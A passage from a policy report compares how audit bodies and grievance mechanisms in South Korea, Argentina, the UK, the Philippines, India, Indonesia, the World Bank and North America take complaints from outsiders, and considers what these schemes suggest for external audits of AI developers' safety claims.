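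No verdict is known in the cases against the board's own people. The Korea Times' *State audit agency apologizes for sitting commissioner's indictment* (2026) reported that the board apologised after the indictment of Yoo, its first sitting commissioner to face charges. In November a court convicted three of Yoon's former aides. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon's senior aide gets suspended prison term over presidential residence relocation* (2026), they had abused their power by telling officials to divert interior ministry funds to the renovation of the residence. The indictment put the sum at 2.09 billion won. The spending on the move was one of the subjects the review committee had declined to examine in 2022. An audit of it might have found the diversion years earlier.

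The board is supposed to work independently, but the Korean constitution places it under the president, so the auditors were examining the office above their own. PSPD could force the board to decide whether to audit, but it had no influence over how the board carried out the audit.

### Argentina's open call

Argentina's General Audit Office lets civil society organisations propose public institutions or programmes for the next year's audit plan without collecting signatures, under a scheme called participatory planning. *Citizen Participation in Latin America's Supreme Audit Institutions* (Mendiburu, 2020) traces the idea to a single request. In 2002 three organisations that worked with disabled people learned that the office was going to audit public transport, and they asked it to include accessibility. The auditors agreed, and disabled people helped them gather evidence. The auditors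 found that passengers could not use the ramps on the city's buses at rush hour, so they reported that the service was breaking the law.

Other groups then began to send in requests, but they often missed the planning season and approached whichever official they happened to know. The office has therefore tied the process to its calendar:

1. From 15 February to 15 March, organisations submit proposals through a form on its website.
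2. By the end of May, staff hold a workshop with any organisation whose proposal needs clarification.
3. In November, the office's president and planning staff meet the organisations and announce which proposals they have put in the plan. Every organisation also receives a written reply.

Groups that propose a review under the scheme get an answer in front of the other groups that asked, but they have no right to a review, because the office can reject every proposal.

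Some middle-ranking staff feared that the scheme would bias the office's work towards the interests of a few groups. Its defenders replied that auditors must substantiate what citizens tell them, as they would any other evidence. Staff also learned from meeting the public how little people knew about the office, which persuaded some of them that the exercise was worthwhile.

The open call brought the office a manageable number of proposals. The yearly figures for 2010 to 2018 add up to 252, an average of 28 a year, although Mendiburu's printed total is 183. The busiest year was 2018, with 48 proposals from 20 organisations. Only 45 organisations took part over the nine years, and one of them, the Civil Association for Equality and Justice, made 42 of the proposals. The figures come from an earlier review that Mendiburu wrote with two colleagues and that the association published, so one of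 the scheme's main users helped assess it.

The office sorts proposals into accepted, not accepted and outside its mandate. Mendiburu found that the office accepted a growing number and that proposals outside its mandate almost disappeared. The organisations had presumably learned what the office can audit, which would be an advantage of explaining refusals. He also found that the office needed better data on the scheme and lacked good measures of what the resulting audits had changed.

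He also criticises who takes part and how. Most of the organisations are based in Buenos Aires, so communities in the provinces rarely propose audits of the programmes that affect them. The website form replaced a meeting at which the groups had presented their proposals in person. One participant asked how the office chooses between three different proposals when it can audit only one. A joint meeting would let the organisations agree on their priorities beforehand. The organisations also deal mainly with the official in charge of citizen participation and have little contact with the auditors, whereas in the Philippines' joint audits citizens work on the audit team.

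Mendiburu credits the scheme's survival largely to the commitment of two successive presidents of the office, which makes the right to be heard fragile. The scheme was still running at the end of 2022, when the office told the organisations which of their proposals it had included in the 2023 plan, according to El Auditor's *organizaciones civiles*. The city of Buenos Aires has since opened a similar call.

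### Super-complaints in the United Kingdom

A super-complaint is about a whole market or a widespread practice rather than one customer's bad experience. Britain first used super-complaints in consumer law. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, organisations designated by ministers may complain to the authority that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers, and the authority must publish a reasoned reply within a fixed time. Other groups can still write to the authority, but it does not have to publish a reply to them.

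The Online Safety Act 2023 extends the idea to online platforms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, receives the complaints. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* came into force on 31 December 2025. SCL's *Super-complaints regime for online safety due to come into force* (2025) lists three grounds for a complaint: significant harm to users or the public, a significant adverse effect on their freedom of expression, or some other significant adverse impact on them. Complainants need not wait for any of these to happen, because a material risk from a platform's features or conduct is enough. A similar rule would suit complaints about AI safeguards.

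The UK government's *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements summary of responses* states that complaints under the scheme should concern systemic issues across several services, and may concern a single service only in exceptional circumstances. The Midas Project complained about one company and one model, so under an equivalent rule it would have had to show that the case was exceptional or that other developers were also skipping their safeguards.

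Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* sets out four tests an organisation must meet to file a complaint. The online safety scheme has no list of approved complainants, unlike the Enterprise Act, and individuals cannot file. An organisation must represent users, the public or a particular group of people, and must routinely make a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety. Ofcom must also be able to rely on it to act independently of the platforms and to have regard to Ofcom's guidance on complaints.

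An organisation can pass the independence test while taking money from platforms and even having their representatives in its governance, according to the parliamentary debate in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*. Ministers wanted to admit a wide range of organisations while discouraging vexatious complaints, and a ban on industry money might have excluded many charities. But someone must then judge whether a partly industry-funded group is independent enough. The same question would arise in AI safety, where developers fund some of the outside research on their own models.

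The organisation has to give Ofcom evidence that it meets these tests as well as evidence about the platforms. The consumer organisation Which? (2025) supported the scheme but thought Ofcom's draft guidance interpreted the regulations too restrictively and would make it very hard for organisations with robust evidence of harm to bring a complaint. As a likely complainant, Which? has an interest in an easier procedure, but it also has the experience to know what makes a procedure unworkable. According to its *Statement and Guidance* (2025), Ofcom published the final version on 10 February 2026.

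### Numbers, initiative or reputation

A national organisation with a famous target can easily collect 300 signatures. PSPD collected more than 600 in two weeks. The village of Jangjeom had fewer than 300 residents, so they must have found supporters elsewhere to reach the threshold. A signature threshold favours large or well-connected groups, regardless of how strong their evidence is.

Seoul's city government has a lower threshold. Jo reported in *Seoul City Lowers 'Citizen Audit' Request Age to 18* that 50 residents, or a civil society organisation with 100 regular members, can request an audit under the city's scheme. Some evidence suggests that audits by the city's ombudsman committee lead to action. In *실제로 이행했다” 서울시, 주민감사 조치 사항 98.3% 반영*, Son reports a study that found public bodies had carried out 351 of the 357 measures arising from audits between 2015 and 2024. Two of the committee's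 own ombudsmen wrote the study, and the figure doesn't cover requests that never led to an audit. Still, it doesn't suggest that making audits easier to request has allowed officials to ignore them.

A signature threshold does not keep out political requests either. After Yoon's office barred the broadcaster MBC from the presidential plane in 2022, conservative groups requested an audit of the foundation that supervises MBC. Shin (2026), in *[2026 국감] 김기표 "유병호 취임 후 감사위원회 의결없는 수사요청 크게 늘어"*, reports that the board opened an audit and, while it was under way, sent prosecutors material accusing the foundation's chair and two others of obstructing it. The police dropped the case against the chair in May 2026 for lack of evidence. The account draws on figures obtained by a politician from the party opposed to Yoon. A group's politics do not make its request wrong, but a rival AI company could also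 find 300 people willing to sign a request, and only examining the evidence would show whether the request had merit.

The Korean board has to screen requests anyway, since it turns down most of them. The Argentine office screens proposals without any threshold and receives only a few dozen a year, which suggests that an open call may not overwhelm an audit body. However, the Argentine office promises only an answer, so people gain little by flooding it. A company under competitive pressure might gain much more from an audit of its rival.

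When only trusted organisations may complain, the audit body receives fewer hopeless cases and can expect complainants to understand the law. But deciding whom to trust is difficult. Mendiburu describes a cautionary case from Colombia, where civic groups could contribute to certain audits of public bodies. In 2006, after doubts arose about some participants, the head of the audit office excluded trade unions. A later head tried to define the eligible groups more precisely and relaunch the scheme, but participation never returned to its early level. Published criteria like Ofcom's make such exclusions harder than a list that an official can edit, although they still favour organisations with a long public record. The EU is even more restrictive, allowing only its own scientific panel to send qualified alerts about general-purpose AI models.

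The best evidence about an AI model may come from a lone researcher who has found a way round its safeguards. She would fail Ofcom's test because she is not an organisation, and in Korea she would need 299 other people to sign. An established group could file on her behalf if the rules allowed it to submit other people's findings. The group would have to check her work first, which would filter out some weak requests, but it could also turn her away. She would then need another route, such as an open call with a reply by a fixed date.

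## Citizens as auditors: the Philippines, India and Indonesia

The civic group that requested an audit of South Korea's presidential office had no part in conducting it. In the Philippines, by contrast, the Commission on Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, has put members of civil society organisations on some of its audit teams since 2012. They inspect sites, interview residents and help write the findings. India went further and made village assemblies responsible for auditing local public works. In Indonesia, an economist ran an experiment that compared government audits with monitoring by villagers, which gives some idea of how much each can achieve.

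### When outside information becomes evidence

Public auditors must base their conclusions on sufficient and appropriate evidence in every type of audit, according to UNDESA and International Budget Partnership's handbook *Strengthening Budget Credibility through External Audits* (2023). Under INTOSAI's principles, evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and appropriate when it is relevant, valid and reliable.

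Suppose a parent photographs a dry tap in a school. The photograph is relevant to whether the school has water, but it is weak evidence on its own because an auditor cannot tell which school it shows or how long the water had been off. It would be stronger evidence if location data tied it to the school, a second inspector also saw the tap and the headteacher had a chance to explain. To draw conclusions about the city's schools in general, the auditor would also have to visit many others, including some that nobody had complained about.

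Civil society groups often carry out their own "social audits", in which residents check public spending or services, but they follow different rules from state auditors. The Philippine commission calls this difference a major challenge in an account published in 2022 by INTOSAI's environmental auditing group, INTOSAI WGEA. The commission must follow international standards and local law, and some of its evidence may end up in court. The law also forbids it to disclose information about an audit in progress, whereas civil society groups normally take warning signs straight to the public or the press.

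### Joining a Philippine audit team

The commission needed help because it had fewer than 7,000 auditors for more than 161,000 government units when it started the scheme, according to *Featured Commitment* by the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments pledge reforms. Outsiders can also know things that auditors do not. Baimyrzaeva and Kose (2014) argue in *The Role of Supreme Audit Institutions in Improving Citizen Participation in Governance* that complaints can point auditors towards suspected fraud. Maria Gracia Pulido Tan, the chair who founded the scheme, describes in the Inquirer's *Citizen participatory audit* a "Citizens' Desk" that she set up in her first month with a second-hand mobile phone. The texts it received produced many useful leads, including complaints against the commission's own auditors.

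The public can suggest subjects at the commission's annual dialogues, but the commission chooses among them. It then looks for partner organisations, usually ones that already work on the subject. They must have no conflict of interest with the project, be willing to work unpaid and be able to supply people. *Citizen Participatory Audit in the Philippines* adds that they must have an established record and have complied with tax law.

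The commission also requires that there be "no adverse feedback" about an organisation or its leaders, which is vague enough to exclude a group whose work has annoyed officials. But the commission has admitted at least one critic, Anthony Septimo of Diaspora for Good Governance. He took part in the first audit and became, in the commission's words, one of its "staunch champions". The commission presents this as a success, although people who join the team might become less willing to criticise it.

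Partner organisations nominate members for training, which state auditors also attend. The training lasted three days for the first audit and five days for a later audit of rubbish collection in Quezon City. The first group of citizen auditors included an engineer, an accountant and a social worker.

After the training, the commission formally deputises each volunteer, who signs several undertakings:

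- a statement that the volunteer knows of nothing that might impair their independence, with a duty to report in writing anything that later does;
- a notarised promise not to reveal confidential information unless the commission permits it in writing or a court orders it, with possible civil or criminal liability for a breach;
- a waiver of claims against the commission for accidental injury.

In return, volunteers see the same documents as the state auditors, unlike the Dutch students whose universities refused them access.

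The full team then agrees on the audit plan and goes into the field. The commission describes several steps that help turn a volunteer's observation into audit evidence.

| What the team does | Doubt it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Volunteers declare their independence | Does the observer have a stake in the result? |
| Everyone trains on the same survey and inspection forms | Did they all record the same thing in the same way? |
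| Inspectors attach location data to their photographs | Does the picture show the right place? |
| The team visits a sample of sites | Is the fault typical? |
| A state auditor usually works with the volunteer and co-signs the working paper | Did anyone else check it? |
| The auditee comments in writing and at a final meeting | Is there an innocent explanation? |

In Quezon City, volunteers from an organisation of day-care workers and parents helped design a survey of residents. The volunteers had learned survey methods from the charity Oxfam. Most of the interviewers were citizens, and the team discussed the fieldwork with them afterwards. The team had tested the questionnaire on randomly chosen city government employees. This could reveal confusing questions, but city employees are a poor stand-in for residents, especially in an audit of the city's own service.

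Volunteers draft the parts of the report that cover their own work, and the team leader edits and combines them. The guidelines for the pilot audits let volunteers co-sign working papers, the report or both. *Citizen Participatory Audit in the Philippines* describes volunteers' views on method as carrying equal weight, but if team members disagree, the dispute goes up through the supervisor and the director to the commission's three heads, whose decision is final. From the start, Pulido Tan wanted citizens to do the less technical work under the commission's control, and she ruled out any parallel audit by them.

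A volunteer who thinks a report is too lenient can therefore argue with her colleagues but cannot publish the evidence. A citizen on the South Korean team might have noticed the alleged obstruction of the residence audit, but if she had signed an undertaking like the Philippine one, she would have needed the board's permission or a court order to tell anyone.

### Counting toilets in Metro Manila

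One of the larger participatory audits examined public school buildings in Metro Manila between September 2019 and February 2020. According to Manila Bulletin's *Unsanitary toilets found in several Metro Manila schools* (2021), two teams covered 158 of the region's 792 public schools. The commission says that 44 citizen auditors and 23 of its own took part, and that it could not have carried out such labour-intensive audits without volunteers. The volunteers came from groups including two federations of disabled people and a children's charity. Three retired state auditors who had once audited the education department joined them.

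The criteria came from the government's building manual, which required one toilet for every 50 girls and one for every 100 boys. The teams inspected the buildings and held group discussions in most of the schools. On the ground floor, 61 schools met the standard for girls and 50 did not, while 69 met the standard for boys and 41 did not. Upstairs, almost none of the 158 schools met all the standards. In ten schools the inspectors also found toilets that were dirty or out of use for lack of water, often because the pressure was too low to reach the upper floors.

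The audit was well suited to volunteers because the rule was a ratio. An inspector needed only to count heads and tour the building, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the check. The disability groups also had expert knowledge of whether people could use the buildings. But the figures for girls and boys each cover only about 110 schools, and Manila Bulletin does not explain what happened to the rest or how the teams chose their sample. The audit is good evidence about the schools the teams visited but weaker evidence about the other 634.

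Other audits combine observation with a review of records. In 2016 a team examined the disaster fund of the northern city of Tuguegarao. The Commission on Audit's *The implementation of the LDRRM Program* describes how the auditors surveyed rescue volunteers and people who had received relief goods, inspected sites and reviewed the accounts. They found that the city had left planned projects undone and much of the fund unspent, and that it lacked complete documents for 4 million pesos of spending. Residents could describe weaknesses in how the city had distributed relief after a typhoon, but the auditors needed access to the accounts to find the missing documents.

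The auditors also found that the city had not used money donated by other local governments and told it to return the money. Managers replied that they had spent it on deep wells in areas hit by typhoons. The team asked for the documents and planned to inspect the wells. This is how the auditee's right to reply should work, since the city could correct a possible mistake in the finding but still had to prove its explanation.

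### What follows a finding in the Philippines

Governments often fail to act on audit findings, whether or not citizens take part in the audits. UNDESA and International Budget Partnership cite a 2020 survey in which audit institutions reported that governments had mostly or fully carried out only half of their recommendations. Schouten writes in *Unleashing the Potential of Public Audits* that most countries keep no record of how governments respond to recommendations, which makes the problem hard to measure. She reports that many experts think governments face too little pressure to act.

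The Philippine commission believes that citizens supply some of that pressure. Its first participatory audit examined the KAMANAVA flood-control project in three cities of Metro Manila. The public works department began carrying out the recommendations before the report came out, and the commission credits the "push" from the citizens' presence. The same claim about participatory audits in general appears in a government pledge published by Open Government Partnership.

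There is little evidence for this. The department had signed the agreement that set up the audit, and its head attended the launch at one of the project's pumping stations. The commission's selection criteria also favoured projects where a short audit could get immediate results. The department might have acted quickly anyway, and nobody compared the project with a similar one that state auditors had examined alone.

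A later pilot, on school construction, had more serious findings, which led the commission to upgrade the report to a fraud report, according to Open Government Partnership. Filipino civil society groups nevertheless told the same organisation that the process had no coercive power to hold officials to account. *Keys to effective participatory audit*, by G-Watch, a Philippine group that monitors public spending, recalls the complaint that citizen watchdogs were "all bark but no bite" because they could not make the government respond.

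A 2025 scandal over flood control showed how little of the country's spending the participatory audits had reached. *To Make a Dent on the Flood Control Plunder* (Aceron, 2025) describes allegations that officials and contractors had designed much of a budget of more than a trillion pesos for plunder. Suspicion also fell on people in the Commission on Audit. In *'Dalawa lang ang audit team member'* ("There are only two audit team members"), Gatchalian (2025) reported that an auditor blamed a lack of staff.

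That December, the commission handed investigators four fraud reports on projects worth 330 million pesos in Bulacan, a province north of Manila. Manila Bulletin's *COA submits to ICI findings on P330-M 'ghost' flood control projects* (2025) reports that a special audit team found that some structures did not exist, some projects had been relocated and some claims of completed work were unsupported. The team recommended prosecutions. The projects belonged to a district office of the public works department, which had run KAMANAVA.

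In its own pilot, G-Watch sent citizens to spot-check flood-control projects, and they identified several that might be missing or substandard. They could check new construction but found some other kinds of work hard or impossible to monitor. G-Watch concluded that such checks can show what needs a proper audit. The commission's scheme had the expertise to follow up leads like these but grew slowly. The commission adopted a resolution to make the method permanent in 2018 but approved its first annual plan of participatory audits only in September 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA institutionalizing Citizen Participatory Audit* (2023).

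### India's social audits

Philippine volunteers join an audit at the commission's invitation. In India, the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 made social audits compulsory. The Act entitled rural households to 100 days of paid manual work a year, largely on local projects such as roads and ponds. Officials could steal from the programme by inventing workers, underpaying real ones or billing for materials that never arrived.

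The act therefore required the gram sabha, an assembly of a village's registered voters, to carry out regular social audits of all the projects in its area. The village council had to provide the wage rolls, bills, vouchers and measurement books. This gave villagers a legal right to the records, which outside watchdogs normally lack. National rules issued in 2011 required an audit at least every six months and an independent unit in each state to support the work.

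Andhra Pradesh, in the south-east, was the first state to run such audits on a large scale. Trained auditors, many of them young people from workers' families, took the official records from door to door. If the roll showed that a woman had worked 30 days and she said she had worked 12, the auditors had found 18 days of unexplained wages. They also inspected the works. They then read out their findings at a public hearing, where the officials had to respond in front of the workers.

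The best-known study of the results is *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (2014), by the economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen. They used official audit reports from 300 village councils in eight districts of Andhra Pradesh, covering up to three rounds of audits between 2006 and 2010. The auditors found many irregularities, including unpaid wages, invented workers, missing records and inflated bills for materials.

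If the audits had deterred theft, later rounds should have found less of it. Afridi and Iversen found a modest fall in the amount lost per irregularity involving labour, but irregularities involving materials became more common. They suggest that officials moved from thefts that workers could easily notice to ones that were harder to detect. Alternatively, the auditors may have improved with practice and found irregularities they would have missed earlier. The study cannot fully separate these explanations because it relies on audit records and has no comparison group of villages without audits.

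The figures on consequences are clearer. The authorities had not recovered about 87% of the missing money. Fewer than 1% of the irregularities for which auditors held an official responsible led to suspension, dismissal or criminal proceedings. Villagers and auditors had identified the irregularities, but only the administration could punish the officials responsible. An official who saw one round of audits pass without penalties had little reason to fear the next.

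In December 2025 India's parliament passed a law, VB-G RAM G, to replace the 2005 act. It raises the guarantee to 125 days and keeps social audits by the gram sabha. Whether these audits deter more theft than the old ones will depend largely on what the states do with the findings.

### Olken's experiment in Indonesia

The Philippine and Indian cases do not show how much citizens add, because neither offers a fair comparison. The economist Benjamin Olken arranged one in Indonesia and published the results in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). He worked with 608 villages on Java that were about to build small roads with money from a national development programme.

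Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken chose some villages at random and told them before construction began that the central audit agency would definitely examine their project. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

He separately tested two ways to increase participation. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money. In others, the team included an anonymous comment form with the invitations, and the organisers summarised the comments at the meeting.

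Olken could not rely on the villages' own accounts or on complaints to find out how much money had gone missing, so he made an independent estimate of what each road should have cost. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages and hours. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team also built short test roads with known quantities to see how much the engineers would later find.

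Missing spending was then the gap between the two figures:

missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

If a village reported 100 million rupiah and the engineers estimated 80 million, the result would be 0.22, or about 22 percentage points. An error in the estimated losses would make corruption look higher or lower than it was. But it would affect all groups of villages similarly, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the totals.

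Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent to 19 percent. The invitations brought more people to the meetings, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms had a statistically significant effect on missing spending overall.

Participation did reduce missing wages, but it had no visible effect on materials, which made up about three quarters of the spending. Labourers know when someone has kept part of their pay and have good reason to object, but few people can tell when a road contains too little gravel, and the loss falls on nobody in particular. Comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when neighbourhood heads did, perhaps because the heads gave them to people who would not make trouble.

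This is strong evidence that professional audits can reduce corruption, and that inviting people to meetings is no substitute for them. It is weaker evidence about the Philippine and Indian schemes, because Olken's villagers received an invitation or a form, while the citizen auditors had training and access to the accounts. The experiment also did not test whether citizens could make a professional audit work better.

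Even in villages that knew for certain that auditors were coming, close to a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors mostly reported procedural faults, such as incomplete receipts, which rarely prove theft. In Java, as in Andhra Pradesh, an audit did not guarantee that theft would be punished. Still, officials seem to have feared the auditors enough to steal less, at least in the one project that Olken measured.

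### From village roads to AI models

Members of the public who use an AI model are in a similar position to the Javanese labourers. They can document a jailbreak or a harmful answer from their own sessions, but they cannot easily check a developer's internal records, just as the labourers could not easily check the gravel. The village studies support using outside findings to decide where auditors should look, but they give no reason to think that volunteers could settle whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

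Professional auditors would also find such a claim harder to check than a road. Olken's engineers could compare a road's reported cost with the road itself, and the Manila teams had a ratio from a building manual. Many safety claims have no such benchmark, as Mowshowitz complained of Anthropic's biology tests. Even an auditor who had every file would need the company to have set a passing score in advance. Some claims also concern disasters that have not happened, and years without one may reflect good safeguards or luck.

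It is also uncertain whether audits would deter a frontier developer as they deterred village officials. The officials were handling small sums and had to face their neighbours when the auditors read out the results. A developer has lawyers and may have billions of dollars at stake in a release. But there are only a handful of such companies, so a government could audit all of them every year, which would be impossible with Indonesia's tens of thousands of villages. It would be harder to find enough auditors who understand the models, whereas Indonesia could send an existing agency.

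The Philippine undertakings partly address developers' worries about confidentiality, because a few vetted outsiders could see the evidence under a legally binding promise of secrecy. But a leaked method for defeating a model's safeguards could be dangerous, unlike a leaked count of school toilets. Developers would therefore probably insist on stricter vetting and more expertise, and many of the people who could meet both demands have worked for a developer or been paid by one.

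## Complaints that an institution broke its own rules: the World Bank and North America's environmental commission

The auditors in Manila and Java compared officials' work with standards set by others, whereas the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The World Bank has taken such complaints since 1993, when it created the Inspection Panel. People can go to the Panel if they believe that a project the Bank finances has harmed them because the Bank ignored its own policies. In 1994 Canada, Mexico and the United States set up a similar process for complaints that one of them was failing to enforce its environmental laws. In both schemes a professional unit carries out the inquiry, but governments decide whether it may begin, and some of those governments have a stake in the result.

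### Who may complain to the World Bank

The Panel has three members, who each serve a single five-year term. Its current governing resolution (World Bank, 2025) bars them from working for the Bank afterwards, so they have no future job there to protect. The Bank's president nominates the members and its executive directors appoint them. These directors form the Bank's Board and represent its member countries, including borrowers.

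A request must come from two or more people in the borrowing country who share an interest or concern. In an early review, the World Bank's Board settled that any two such people count as "a community of persons", the phrase used in the resolution. A local representative can file for them with written proof of authority. A foreign group can do so only if the requesters say they have no suitable local representative and the Board accepts this. An international campaign group therefore cannot file on its own account. An executive director can also request an investigation of a serious violation, and the Board can order one at any time.

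The requesters have to describe how the project has harmed them, or is likely to, and what the Bank did or failed to do. They must first have raised the problem with the Bank's management and found the answer inadequate. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) let requesters write in their own language and ask the Panel to keep their names secret. They don't need to use a form or name the policy they think the Bank broke. For recent projects, they can file a request until 15 months after the loan closes. The Panel rejects anonymous and frivolous requests, complaints about the award of contracts, and requests that repeat earlier ones without adding anything new.

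In April 2020, nine residents of Kirtipur, a municipality on the southern side of Kathmandu, filed a request with the World Bank Inspection Panel, which accepts requests from two or more people. According to the Panel's *Quarterly eNewsletter October 2020* (2020), they said that a dry port (an inland freight terminal) at nearby Chobhar was harming them and that the Bank had not complied with its policies. The Panel prefers to visit a site and meet the requesters before it recommends an investigation, but the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped travel to Nepal. The Panel therefore had its deadline postponed until four weeks after a visit became possible.

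### From management's reply to the Board's decision

Once the Panel registers a request, management must answer it with evidence and take one of four positions. It can maintain that the Bank complied, admit that it failed and say how it will comply, blame the borrower or other outside causes, or accept part of the blame. The resolution forbids management from taking its case to the Board separately during this process.

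The Panel then checks whether the request is eligible and decides whether to recommend an investigation. It considers whether the project could plausibly have caused the harm, how serious the matter is and whether management has already offered an adequate remedy. It can recommend against investigating an eligible request, for example because management has promised suitable remedies. At this stage it is not allowed to say whether the Bank broke its rules.

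The Board has little room to refuse an investigation. The Panel's recommendation takes effect after ten business days unless a director asks for a discussion, and the directors may then discuss only six technical criteria, such as the number of requesters and the date of the loan. If the request meets them, the resolution commits the Board to authorise the investigation without judging the merits. A director who wanted to protect a project could still dispute the criteria, including the requirement that the request allege a "serious violation", which is somewhat open to argument.

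| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Panel | 15 business days |
| Reply to the request | Management | 21 business days |
| Eligibility and recommendation | Panel | 21 business days |
| Decision on an investigation | Board | 10 business days if no director asks for a discussion |
| Offer of dispute resolution | Dispute Resolution Service | 30 business days |
| Investigation plan | Panel | 6 weeks |
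| Investigation | Panel | 6 months, as a target |
| Proposed action plan | Management | 6 weeks |

If everyone keeps to these limits, a case takes a little over 13 months from the request to the proposed action plan. The World Bank Inspection Panel handles few cases at a time. In the 2025 fiscal year, it dealt with eight new requests, registered six of them and completed six eligibility assessments, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

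### The investigation and the action plan

The Panel may read all the relevant records and question any member of staff who can contribute information. It also hires experts and interviews the requesters. But it needs the borrowing government's consent to inspect a site, and it must ask the Bank's own legal department for advice on the Bank's rights and obligations.

The investigators compare the requesters' situation with what it would have been without the project. Villagers have suffered harm if a road project destroys their well, but not if a clinic promised as part of the project is never built, because they had no clinic before. The Panel discusses only harm caused at least partly by a serious failure by the Bank to follow its policies. It cannot halt a project while it investigates, but it can warn the Board of imminent or irreversible damage.

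Before the public sees the result, the requesters receive a table of the findings and can read the full report at a Bank office on two consecutive working days, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make copies. The World Bank's *Conclusion of the Inspection Panel Toolkit Review* (2020) lists this early access among the reforms adopted in 2018. The access is meant to help the requesters when management consults them about the action plan.

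Management writes that plan. The Panel may tell the Board whether the consultation was adequate, but the Board may not ask the Panel whether the plan would repair the damage. The Board approves the plan, and the Bank publishes the investigation report within two weeks of the Board's meeting. In April 2025, for example, the World Bank Inspection Panel (2025) announced that the Board had discussed the Panel's report on a project at Ruaha National Park in Tanzania and approved management's plan.

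Management also monitors its own progress on action plans. The World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) is the latest in a series of twice-yearly reports that the Board's development committee asked for, beginning in 2016. Despite these reports, the Bank's own evaluation group accused managers of failing to carry out action plans properly, according to Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*.

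The Board responded in 2020 by allowing the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors to verify an action plan, with the Board's approval in each case. The Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions about matters such as the urgency of the remedy, the number of people affected and the risk of retaliation. It recommends a site visit if at least six answers are yes, a review of documents for three to five, and no verification for fewer. This improves on self-reporting, but in a small case management can still be the only party reporting on whether it fixed the problems.

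### Dispute resolution after 2020

The same reform created the Dispute Resolution Service. When the Board authorises an investigation, the service offers the requesters and the borrower a chance to negotiate first. Both must agree to take part, and either can withdraw. They have a year, which they can extend by six months. The Panel closes the case if they sign an agreement. Otherwise it investigates, but it cannot use anything the parties disclosed only in the talks.

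Many requesters may prefer this, since a family that has lost its land probably wants compensation more than a ruling on the Bank's conduct. But nobody then establishes whether the Bank broke its rules, and the parties can keep their agreement secret. Under the Panel's procedures, eligible issues that the agreement doesn't resolve return to the Panel. Under the resolution, however, the case closes once the parties sign, and the procedures state that the resolution prevails in any conflict.

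Kristen Genovese of the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, a Dutch group, told Devex she was concerned about the time limit on the talks and about making requesters allege a serious violation before they could negotiate. She thought such a high bar defeated the purpose of a quick and creative settlement. Accountability Counsel campaigned for changes, and its *2017-2020 Inspection Panel Toolkit Reform Process* reports that the Board adopted many of the group's recommendations but calls the last stage of the reform "particularly closed-off". Since March 2025 the Panel and the service have been separate bodies that each report to the Board. If talks run for the full 18 months and then fail, the case would last more than two and a half years.

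### Complaints about unenforced environmental law

The Commission for Environmental Cooperation in Montreal runs the North American scheme. Its secretariat handles the complaints, which it calls submissions, and its council consists of the three countries' environment ministers or their equivalents. The scheme began under a side agreement to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement, and has operated under NAFTA's successor, the USMCA, since July 2020. The relevant articles appear in the commission's *The SEM Process in North America and Relevant Agreements* (2023).

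Any citizen, permanent resident, company or organisation of the three countries may file a submission about any of the three governments. The secretariat first checks that it:

- is in writing in English, French or Spanish and identifies the person filing it;
- names the environmental law at issue and includes enough information, with any documents, for a review;
- appears to be aimed at promoting enforcement rather than harassing industry;
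- says whether anyone has written to the responsible authorities, and what they replied.

The secretariat then decides whether to ask the government for a response. It considers whether the submission alleges harm to the person filing it, whether further study would serve the treaty's environmental goals, whether anyone has tried the remedies available in national law and whether the evidence comes only from the mass media. These points guide the decision, so a submission can go ahead even if the filer has suffered no harm. Someone whose submission falls short has 60 days to revise it.

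The government has 60 days to respond. If it reports that the same matter is before a court or an administrative body, the secretariat must stop. Otherwise the secretariat has another 60 days to decide whether to recommend a factual record, a published account of the facts that leaves readers to judge whether the government enforced its law. The secretariat prepares the record only if at least two of the three council members instruct it to. It then has 120 days to write a draft. The governments have 30 days to comment on its accuracy, and the secretariat must incorporate their comments in the final version.

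The Commission for Environmental Cooperation received 117 submissions between 1994 and the end of 2025, of which 66 concerned Mexico, 34 Canada, 15 the United States and 2 both Canada and the United States. According to its *CEC Annual Report 2025*, 80 of them met the initial requirements and the secretariat published 30 factual records. The commission spent about 440,000 Canadian dollars on submissions in 2025, only 3% of its expenses, although its accounts list salaries separately.

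Submissions used to lead to a factual record more often. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), a review written by the Environmental Law Institute, found that 11 of the 28 submissions filed from 1995 to 2000 led to one (39%), compared with 2 of the 14 filed from 2013 to 2018 (14%). Both percentages are based on few cases. Two of the later submissions were still open, and the later rate would double if both succeeded.

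### A vote with no deadline

The treaty's time limits for the secretariat and the governments add up to about 11 months from the submission to the published record. But the treaty sets no limit for the council's vote, where submissions now stall.

A submission to North America's environmental commission about the Tren Maya, a railway around Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, has been stalled for years. Six groups and 19 individuals filed it in July 2022. They alleged that Mexico had not properly assessed the environmental effects of one section in Quintana Roo, because it had split the project into segments and overlooked the combined damage. They also said that the soil studies ignored the fragility of the local limestone, which raised the risk that the line would sink.

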